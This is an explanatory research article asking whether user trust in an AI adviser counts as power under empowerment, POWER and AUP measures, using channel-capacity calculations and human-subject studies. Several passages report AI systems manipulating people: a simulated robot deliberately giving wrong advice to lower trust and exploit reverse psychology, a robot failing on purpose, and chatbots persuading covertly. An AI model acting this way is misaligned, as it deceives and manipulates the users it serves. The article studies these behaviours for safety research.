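# Does user trust in an AI count as power under attainable-utility and empowerment measures?

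## The question, the three measures and a worked example

Researchers in AI safety have proposed several formulas for scoring how much power an AI system has over its surroundings. Three of them are empowerment, POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word) and attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Researchers have mostly illustrated them with simulated agents that change the world by their own movements, such as walking through mazes, pushing crates or disabling an off-switch. An AI assistant that only gives advice changes nothing outside the conversation until a person acts on that advice. The question is whether a formal measure of the assistant's power goes up if people readily do so.

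A person can ignore an AI's advice in a single exchange, but over a long relationship the share of advice they follow can drift upwards, and they need not feel the drift as a loss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) makes this argument against the premise that a person is always free to ignore advice. That premise underlies boxing, a tradition that tries to make an AI safe by letting it do nothing except answer questions. Boxing is related to a long-standing view that the matter is not very pressing because advice is weak. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) stated that systems which simply output a recommendation typically have limited potential to cause harm, and contrasted them with machines that control industrial processes.

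The answer matters to anyone who wants to use the formulas as safeguards. Alexander Turner, who introduced AUP, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that his method does not really help against an AI that manipulates people, except where manipulation is a way to gain power and the method blocks that gain. On his view, a penalty on power discourages an assistant from cultivating trust only if the formula counts trust as power. But such a formula may also penalize an honest assistant because users believe it.

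### Why measure an AI's own power

The measures respond to a practical difficulty in telling a machine what not to do. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would need others for shorting a socket and damaging the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues therefore also consider penalising the robot's influence over its environment in general. Designers might, for example, want the robot to keep its mop water out of a server room even when it has no plan to spill any. Empowerment was their candidate for measuring this influence, though a flawed one.

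Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, approached the same difficulty by treating the design of an AI as a repeated game in which the designers specify a goal, watch the AI go wrong, and correct the goal. Correction only helps if the AI can still do the right thing afterwards, and a factory robot may not be able to if it has already broken the factory's equipment. They proposed that an AI which preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even when nobody has specified it. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the wider aim of building AI agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own, without first fully solving the problem of aligning them with human interests.

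Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned measuring the robot's abilities when the broken vase is a loss to its owner. He suggested that the robot's abilities are easier to specify, because its designers already know what actions it has. Turner agreed that this was a big part of the reason, and said that a person's possible actions are hard to quantify. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much they can lose, provided that the robot's ability to achieve a goal roughly tracks their own. He granted that it does not always. This condition is hard for an adviser to meet, because its abilities consist largely of what other people will do on its advice.

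Both lines of work are still active. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the AUP penalty but criticises it for offering no principled way to set its strength and no guarantee about how often the AI will violate a safety limit. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment as an indicator of how capable language model agents are.

### States, actions and values

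The measures all use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts step by step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The *state* is the robot's battery level, high or low. The *actions* are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, going back to recharge. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, searching on a low battery sometimes leaves the battery low and sometimes drains it completely. A *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step, here 1 for every can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue the robot.

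A *reward function* assigns such numbers to states and actions, so it serves as a goal. A function that rewarded a full battery instead of cans would set a different goal in the same office. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The model assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the past matters only where the state records it. This affects how trust is modelled because a user's willingness to follow advice may depend on how earlier advice turned out. If it does, the modeller has to include that willingness, or the history behind it, in the state.

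Later rewards usually count for less, because the model multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or 0.729, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 10. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there. The *optimal value*, V*, is the highest value that any policy achieves from that state. It measures how well the agent could do at a goal if it pursued that goal from now on, whether or not it ever will. In work on AUP, *attainable utility* means this optimal value.

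The *Q-value* applies the same idea to a single action. It is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Here, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. For the can-collecting robot, the Q-value of searching on a low battery combines the cans it expects to find, the risk of a penalty for needing rescue, and the discounted value of its best course of action from the resulting battery level.

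An MDP has one decision-maker, and everything else is environment. Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works. This includes a robot's own motors and the user of an AI assistant. The modeller represents the user through the transition probabilities, which give the chance that the user makes a particular choice after a particular recommendation. The user's consent, reluctance and second thoughts enter the model only to the extent that they change those probabilities.

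The AUP paper does this when it describes other agents as "implicitly present in the environment (such as humans)". Its penalty compares acting with doing nothing. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that this comparison does not distinguish a person reacting to the AI's action from wind blowing in through a door the AI opened.

### The three measures in brief

*Empowerment*, an introductory survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes empowerment as the number of bits of information that an agent's actions can transmit to a later state of the world. One bit corresponds to a fully reliable choice between two outcomes. POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), measures how well the agent could do on average over many goals. The AUP penalty is the amount by which an action changes what the agent could achieve, summed over a set of goals that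 nobody has asked it to pursue.

Empowerment and POWER measure how much an agent can do in a given situation, whereas AUP penalizes individual actions. An adviser's empowerment or POWER can therefore be higher just because users trust it. Trust can affect an AUP penalty only through how a particular recommendation changes the adviser's prospects, compared with saying nothing.

All three measures depend on what the agent could do. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures an agent's potential to change its future, not whether it is actually changing it. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with a key has more because it could leave. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most goals, and a person under physical restraint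 has little power because most goals become harder to reach.

An adviser that always gives its honest opinion has the same empowerment and the same POWER as one that steers people for its own ends, if people would respond to both in the same way. To compute either score, the modeller needs a *response model*, a rule for what the user would do after every possible recommendation, including those the adviser never makes. The exception is *effective empowerment*, a variant that counts only the information an agent's actions carry under the policy it really follows. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses this variant.

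### An adviser with four options

A small example lets us compare the measures on equal terms. A user must choose one of four options (A, B, C and D), such as job offers. An AI adviser's only action is to recommend one of them. With probability q, the *follow rate*, the user takes the recommended option because the adviser recommended it. Otherwise the user picks one of the four at random, with equal chances.

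A random pick lands on the recommended option a quarter of the time, so the user chooses that option with probability q + (1 − q)/4 and each of the other three with probability (1 − q)/4.

| Follow rate q | Chance of the recommended option | Chance of each other option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Recommending an option raises its chance of being chosen from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.75q, an increase of 0.375 at q = 0.5. The recommendation has no effect at q = 0, although it still matches the user's choice one time in four, and at q = 1 the adviser in effect makes the choice.

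Written as an MDP, the example has a starting state, four actions (the recommendations) and four outcome states, one for each option the user might take. The probabilities in the table are the whole *environment model*, which represents the user only by the number q.

Oberman's model of an advice-only AI has the same structure. The human follows the message with some probability, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. He describes a probability of 0 as a boxed oracle and a probability of 1 as a direct agent acting through the human. In his model, a human who doesn't follow the message takes a settled course of action. The user in the four-option example instead picks at random, which favors no option and keeps the arithmetic simple. Oberman also lets the adviser's messages raise the probability over time, whereas q is fixed at first here. People who respond to advice in other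 ways, such as doing the opposite, need a different response model.

High follow rates are plausible. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those participants reported that they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% in a control group that had chatted about hobbies. Giving the model access to personal information about the participant raised reported compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the researchers found no reliable difference in compliance between low-stakes and high-stakes advice.

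These percentages are self-reports and not estimates of q. They presumably include some participants who would have done the recommended thing without any advice, and q excludes them. In the four-option example, if 75.6% of users ended up with the recommended option, the follow rate would be only about 0.67, because the other matches would be due to chance.

A high opinion of an adviser does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, with real money at stake. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser nearly a full standard deviation more trustworthy than the human one. Yet average donations did not differ statistically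 significantly between the groups, at £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice.

The result is a good reason to define q by what people do rather than by how much they say they trust the adviser, but it does not show that q was zero. The experimenters did not assign the advisers an amount to recommend, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant already intended to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. When asked directly how it would split the money, the same model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.7. To estimate a follow rate, an experimenter would have to vary the recommendation independently of what the user already wanted.

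## Trust as a pattern of response to advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, and offered a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw a randomly assigned AI-generated portfolio, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios carried over into participants' final choices.

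The same comparison would recover q in the four-option example. The user is more likely to take option A if the adviser recommends A than if it recommends B, and the difference is exactly q because the random picks cancel out. On that reading, q in the pension experiment was about 0.37. However, few participants fully followed or ignored the advice. Of the 81% who revised their portfolios, almost all moved towards the recommendation, but they made only about half of the suggested adjustment.

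The experiment compares only two recommendations, and a sensible saver might have accepted either. To score an adviser's power, a modeller also needs to know how users would respond to a recommendation that no sensible person would want.

### Attitude, compliance and the response model

Trusting an adviser can mean thinking well of it or acting on its advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) distinguish the two in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. They use "trust" for an attitude, the belief that a machine will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves the person vulnerable. This attitude influences compliance, which is a behaviour.

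The influence can be weak, as in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. But Shaw and Nave (2026) found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt a chatbot's answers to reasoning puzzles with little scrutiny.

Compliance is less informative than it looks. An observer who watches an adviser at work sees the observed follow rate:

observed follow rate = Σ π(r) P(r | r)

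π(r) is how often the adviser recommends option r, and P(x | r) is the probability that the user takes option x after that recommendation. The sum runs over the four options. If the adviser never recommends D, π(D) is zero, and the observed rate contains no information about what the user would do if the adviser recommended D.

The response model is the table of probabilities P(x | r), with one row for each possible recommendation. With four recommendations and four options, it has sixteen entries, twelve of which are free to vary because each row must add up to 1. If the adviser always recommends A, the observer can learn only the row for A, which contains three of the twelve free entries. The other nine remain unknown however many times the observer watches.

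A warmer attitude towards the adviser changes its empowerment, POWER or AUP score only if it changes some entry in this table.

### Four users

Four simple users show how much the table can vary behind similar behaviour.

The *blind follower* is the user from the original example, who doesn't examine the recommendation. The number q alone determines every entry in the table.

The *checker* finds k of the four options acceptable. It follows the adviser's recommendation if that option is acceptable and otherwise chooses a default, which is also one of the k. The adviser can therefore bring about k different outcomes. At k = 4 the checker follows every recommendation, just like a blind follower with q = 1.

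The *contrarian* does the opposite of what the adviser recommends. Suppose that, with four options, the contrarian pairs A with B and C with D and always takes the partner of the recommended option. The observed follow rate is zero, but an adviser that understands the pattern can get any option chosen by recommending its partner. A person who avoids the recommended option and picks among the other three at random is much harder to steer, because the adviser can only rule out one option.

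The *committed user* was persuaded once, let's say to take option A, and no longer listens.

| User | After "A" | After "B" | After "C" | After "D" | Follow rate if the adviser only recommends A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower, q = 1 | A | B | C | D | 100% |
| Checker, k = 2 (A and B acceptable, default A) | A | B | A | A | 100% |
| Checker, k = 1 (only A acceptable) | A | A | A | A | 100% |
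| Contrarian | B | A | D | C | 0% |
| Committed user | A | A | A | A | 100% |

Suppose that A is the best job offer and a good adviser recommends it. The blind follower takes A because the adviser recommended it, while the checker with k = 1 takes A because they would accept no other offer. If the two face new offers every year, and the adviser and the checker both identify the best one every time, an observer will see both follow every recommendation. If the adviser recommended B instead of A, the blind follower would take B and the checker would still take A. A good adviser never makes such a recommendation, so a longer record does not help the observer tell them apart.

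The checker with k = 1 and the committed user have identical rows, so they would respond the same way to any recommendation made today. But the checker would have chosen A without any adviser, while the committed user may have chosen it only because of an earlier conversation. To represent this difference in an MDP, the modeller has to give the user at least two states, one before persuasion, in which recommendations affect the choice, and one after it, in which they don't.

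### What people do with wrong advice

Field studies of helpful chatbots have the same limitation as the observer of the good adviser. In their UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues protected participants with an automatic filter that replaced any message it flagged as potentially harmful. Only 0.09% of messages potentially contained harmful advice. The trial therefore informs only the part of the response model that covers appropriate advice. Some of its results fit poorly with the idea that everyone was a strict checker. Participants were more likely to follow advice that they found surprising, and 62% reported following it even on the most severe problems. But both results are correlations, and surprising advice can still be acceptable once a person has heard it.

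Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show more of this pattern. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

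A blind follower would produce two equal percentages, while a checker with k = 1 who knew the answers would produce 100% and 0%. The actual percentages are much closer to equal. If participants either followed blindly, checked successfully or ignored the chatbot on each puzzle, then about 80% of responses were blind, 13% involved a successful check and 7% ignored the advice. This split somewhat overstates blind following, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer on their own.

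Shaw explained in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the follow rates apply only once participants had opened the chat, which they did on more than half of the trials. The accuracy figures allow an estimate that includes the rest. People without a chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles, compared with 71% for people whose chatbot was right and 31% for people whose chatbot was wrong. If a share q of answers came straight from the chatbot and the others were as good as unaided answers, then:

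- with correct advice, q + (1 − q) × 0.46 = 0.71, so q is about 0.46
- with wrong advice, (1 − q) × 0.46 = 0.31, so q is about 0.33

These values are far below 80% or 90% because an adviser has no influence on a puzzle that nobody asks it about. The estimate a modeller should use depends on whether the user in the starting state has already typed in a question or has yet to decide whether to ask. In the later experiments, time pressure, payment for correct answers and feedback all changed how well people did, but a faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy.

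In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first gave the adviser a track record. In the first of their four experiments, 123 psychology students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

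| Adviser's record | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth discussion | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 0.92 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 0.67 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 0.35 |

The last column corrects for chance in the same way as the four-option example. Jones and colleagues estimated that students this unsure would switch answers 40% of the time anyway, so each value shown is the q for which q + (1 − q) × 0.40 equals the observed switching rate.

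When an adviser with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer in the fifth discussion, 96% of students adopted it. The exact figure is uncertain because only 24 students were in this position, but it is direct evidence of how people respond to wrong advice from an adviser with a good record, which a reliable adviser's own history would never provide. The good record did not lead students to judge the next recommendation carefully. Overall, the adviser was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one.

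People are better at checking advice when they know the subject. Across the four experiments, true claims had an advantage over false ones only when participants had been very confident in their initial answers. The same person can evidently check advice on familiar subjects and follow it almost blindly on others, so a response model estimated on one kind of question may not apply to another. The reasons given with the advice may also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But in the pension experiment, adding a short rationale to the recommended portfolio made no detectable difference.

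### How trust changes with experience

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students adjusted to the adviser over successive discussions. An adviser that was always right persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it in the first discussion and 95% in the fourth. For an adviser that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. This learning depended on students being told the answers. Without feedback, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

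Guo and colleagues offer an early mathematical model of this kind of learning. They represent a person's trust in a robot as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The parameter α grows each time the robot succeeds, β grows each time it fails, and the average level of trust is α/(α + β). In their simulations, each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β, to reflect the finding that people react more strongly to a machine's failures. If α is 100 and β is 50, trust is 0.67. One more success raises it to 0.69, while one failure lowers it to 0.59.

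The model also needs a rule that turns trust into behaviour. Guo and colleagues compare two. In both, the person follows a recommendation with probability equal to the average trust. When they don't follow it, the "disuse" user relies on their own judgement, and the "reverse psychology" user does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The disuse user is a blind follower whose q equals their trust, except that they use their own judgement where a blind follower would pick at random. The reverse-psychology user is a mixture of blind follower and contrarian.

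For a choice between two actions and trust t, the robot's recommendation changes the probability of an action by t for a disuse user and by t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1, for a reverse-psychology user. At t = 0.5, the recommendation has no effect on the reverse-psychology user. Below 0.5, it makes this user less likely to take the recommended action, and the effect grows as trust falls. At t = 0.2, the effect is as strong as at t = 0.8, but in the opposite direction.

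In the simulated reconnaissance mission, a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town. At each site, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether the person should put on protective gear, which takes time. Guo and colleagues assign a penalty of 6 points for entering without gear if there is no threat and 110 if there is one. Entering with gear carries a penalty of 50 points if there is no threat and 61 if there is one. The robot plans its recommendations to keep the total penalty low, while taking into account how each one will affect trust.

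With a disuse user, the robot recommends the action it believes to be right. With a reverse-psychology user whose trust is low, it recommends the opposite. The person then usually does the right thing, sees that the advice was wrong, and trusts the robot even less, which makes the next reversal more reliable. When trust is near neutral, the robot even prefers to lower it, because failures count double and low trust is quicker to reach than high trust. This deceptive policy follows from the robot's goal and the response model, in which low trust is worth about as much as high trust, rather than from any instruction to deceive.

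To discourage this, Guo and colleagues add a *trust-seeking reward*, a bonus for every recommendation that turns out to be correct. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing by the last. The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose initial trust is 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How the user behaves | How the robot assumes the user behaves | Robot's reward | Mission score | Final trust |
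|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | Trust-seeking | −833 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | Mission only | −809 | 0.22 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | Trust-seeking | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Disuse | Mission only | −711 | 0.48 |

With a true reverse-psychology user, honesty lowers the robot's score by 65 points. The manipulative robot does better here than when the same user starts with a trust of 0.67, where it scores −798. But if the robot mistakes a disuse user for a reverse-psychology user and reverses its advice, it scores almost 100 points less than a robot that models the user correctly. The trust-seeking reward recovers about half of that loss. An error about the unseen part of the response model can therefore change what the robot does as well as how a modeller would score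 it. These results all come from simulations. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research on reverse psychology between people, but they did not test how common it is towards machines.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, did run experiments with people. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. Here the person vetoes the robot's actions instead of carrying out its advice, but the response model has the same form, with a probability that the person goes along with each action the robot might attempt.

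Chen and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot has to infer the part of the state it cannot see. That part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Using data from 222 online participants, they estimated how trust changes with the robot's performance and how trust affects whether people intervene. People let the robot handle bottles even if they trusted it little, but they let it take the glass only if they trusted it more. Of the four users, these people resemble checkers who accept more options as their trust grows.

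A robot that planned with this trust-POMDP moved the bottles first, to build trust, and left the glass for last. A comparison robot ignored trust and went straight for the glass, which carried the highest reward. Neither robot ever dropped anything. In an online test with 201 participants, people stopped the trust-building robot from taking the glass 31% less often than they stopped the comparison robot. With a real robot and 20 participants, the reduction was 71%. The average trust that people reported over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. People intervened less largely because of the order in which the robot went for the objects, and a score based on average reported trust would miss this effect.

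Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that had a 90% chance of breaking the glass and could fail on purpose. It first reached for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person wary enough to step in when it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36, against −1.65 for a policy that maximized trust. The robot's deliberate failures resemble those in the reconnaissance task, but here they lower excessive trust to match what the robot can do.

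The response model can also change without any success or failure. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test on 60 policy issues in the UK, in which showing people a chatbot's instructions to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue. Both results suggest that q depends on what the user believes about the adviser's aims. A modeller who treats q as fixed assumes that those beliefs will stay the same.

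### Persuasion and commitment

Modeling a user as committed assumes that persuasion works and lasts. Strong evidence supports the first assumption. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted agreement by 13.9 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Of the people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

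The effect extended to money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Maier and colleagues found no such change, but their chatbot was not instructed to raise donations. The difference between the two studies is a further reason not to infer a response model from an adviser's ordinary conduct.

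These experiments compare an AI that argues for something with one that doesn't discuss it, just as the AUP penalty compares acting with doing nothing. They measure one row of the response model against a baseline. To estimate how far an AI could move people in total, an experimenter would also need to have it argue the other side.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who checks recommendations against the facts must be able to recognize false ones, and most participants seemingly could not.

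The evidence that persuasion lasts is much weaker. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable in a new decision about four and a half months after the conversation. On this evidence, the assumption that a user stays committed for good poorly describes someone who has changed their mind about a policy. It fits better when the first decision is hard to undo, such as resigning from a job to accept one of the four offers. The follow-up also did not test whether people who remained persuaded had stopped listening to further arguments, which is the other half of the definition.

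All of these participants had agreed to a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot cannot force people into a conversation designed to persuade them.

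The small effect has two possible explanations in the response model. People may be less responsive to arguments that a chatbot slips into a conversation about something else, which would mean a low q for that kind of message. Or they may be just as responsive but seldom raise the topic, so q is high but the chatbot has few opportunities to influence them. A modeller would represent the second case by limiting when the adviser can act, without changing the table of responses.

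## Channel capacity: how many bits a trusted adviser controls

Empowerment comes from communication theory. An engineer testing a telephone line wants to know how reliably a listener at the far end can tell which message was sent. Empowerment similarly measures how reliably an observer could tell from the results which action an agent took. In the four-option example, the message is the adviser's recommendation r, and the received signal is the option x that the user takes. The response model P(x | r) fully describes this channel.

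Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. If the user's choice is the reading, then

empowerment = max over p(r) of I(R; X), where I(R; X) = H(X) − H(X | R)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty equal to the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 2 bits when four outcomes are equally likely. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the user's choice before hearing the recommendation, and H(X | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I(R; X), is the *mutual information* between recommendation and choice. Mutual information depends on p(r), how often the adviser makes each recommendation, and empowerment is its highest value over all possible p(r).

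### The adviser's score

At a follow rate of 0.5, if the adviser recommends each option a quarter of the time, the user also takes each option a quarter of the time, so H(X) is 2 bits. Once the observer knows the recommendation, the recommended option has a probability of 0.625 and the other three have 0.125 each. The recommended option contributes 0.424 bits of entropy and the others contribute 1.125 in total, leaving 1.549 bits of uncertainty. The recommendation therefore removes 2 − 1.549, or about 0.45 bits. Because this user treats all four recommendations alike, no other mix of recommendations would remove more.

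In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe empowerment informally as the logarithm of the effective number of next states an agent can bring about. The last column of the table converts the bits back into the effective number of states.

| Follow rate q | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
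| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Trust therefore counts as power on this measure, but the power is not proportional to the trust. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.02 bits of channel capacity, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.50 bits. Each change raises the chance that the user takes the recommended option by 7.5 percentage points.

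Jones and colleagues had a language model argue with students about two-choice questions, and their results allow a rough estimate for real people. If the follow rates implied by those results also hold when the adviser agrees with the student, the adviser has about 0.76 bits of empowerment over a student's answer after a perfect record, 0.36 after being right half the time, and 0.09 after always being wrong. The maximum for a two-way choice is 1 bit.

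If the user's response to each recommendation is certain, H(X | R) is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the adviser can produce. A checker who finds k options acceptable gives the adviser log₂ k bits, which is 2 bits at k = 4, 1 bit at k = 2 and 0 bits at k = 1. The k = 2 case shows why the definition takes a maximum. If A and B are acceptable and A is the default, three of the four recommendations lead to A. Making all four equally often would transmit 0.81 bits, but recommending B half the time would transmit 1 bit. For less regular response models, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mixture by repeatedly shifting weight towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

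Once a user has committed to an option, they take it whatever the adviser recommends, so the adviser's empowerment over that choice is zero. By persuading the user to commit, the adviser may therefore reduce its own empowerment from 2 bits to zero.

A result in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern. The paper defines an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions, and proves that when two agents interact, the empowerment of one equals the plasticity of the other. In its poker example, a player with more chips can place more kinds of bet, which makes that player more empowered and gives the opponent more to react to. Likewise, the adviser's empowerment equals the user's responsiveness to advice, so it is zero if the user ignores the adviser, however capable the adviser is.

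### The horizon and the choice of state

In the four-option example, one recommendation leads to one choice. For a longer relationship, the modeller must also decide how far ahead to look. *n-step empowerment* treats a sequence of n actions as a single action and measures the state after the last one. In most of the work that Salge and colleagues survey, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and cannot adjust it later.

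Suppose a user has a follow rate of 0.5 this year, but good advice now would raise it to 0.9 next year. The adviser's one-step empowerment is 0.45 bits. Its two-step empowerment over next year's choice is at least 1.50 bits, because it could give good advice this year and then recommend anything next year. Over a longer horizon, the adviser's current empowerment therefore includes influence from trust it has not yet earned.

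Turner objects that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the agent's discount factor. He also constructs cases where two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path, because empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose a fully trusting user changes jobs every year for five years, and each year the adviser picks one of four new jobs. If the state records only the latest job, the adviser has 2 bits of empowerment. If it records all five, the adviser has 10. Turner suggests that measuring whole paths might fix this, but he prefers POWER.

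Empowerment depends on what the state records, even over a single step. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent that can push a box around a grid. If the agent can sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, where it can produce more outcomes that it can tell apart. If it cannot sense the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere. By the same rule, a chatbot that never learns which job the user took has no empowerment over that choice, even at q = 1. To measure the chatbot's effect on the world, a modeller has to use the state of the world instead of the chatbot's sensor readings.

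Including too much in the state causes the opposite error. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent has maximum empowerment if somebody nearby is writing down its actions, even if the notes affect nothing else. A chat transcript is such a record. If the modeller includes it in the state, an adviser with q = 0 scores the full 2 bits, because the transcript shows what the adviser recommended.

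### Obedience and contrariness

With only two options, the symmetry between obedience and contrariness is easy to see. Suppose that the user follows the recommendation with probability f and otherwise does the opposite. The adviser's empowerment is

1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f)

If a user follows a fraction f of recommendations, the channel capacity is the same at f and 1 − f. A user who follows 90% of recommendations gives the adviser 0.53 bits, and so does a user who follows 10% and does the opposite the rest of the time. At f = 0.5 the capacity is zero, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the user's choice.

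Rising trust can therefore lower empowerment. As f rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user follows five times as much advice, but the adviser's empowerment falls from 0.53 bits to zero. In the simulations by Guo and colleagues, the deceptive robot lowered a reverse-psychology user's trust from 0.33 to 0.22, which would have raised the robot's empowerment over a single decision from about 0.09 bits to 0.24.

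With four options, the contrarian who always takes the partner of the recommended option gives the adviser 2 bits, as many as a perfectly obedient user. A person who never takes the recommended option and picks among the other three at random gives the adviser 0.42 bits, nearly as much as a blind follower with q = 0.5.

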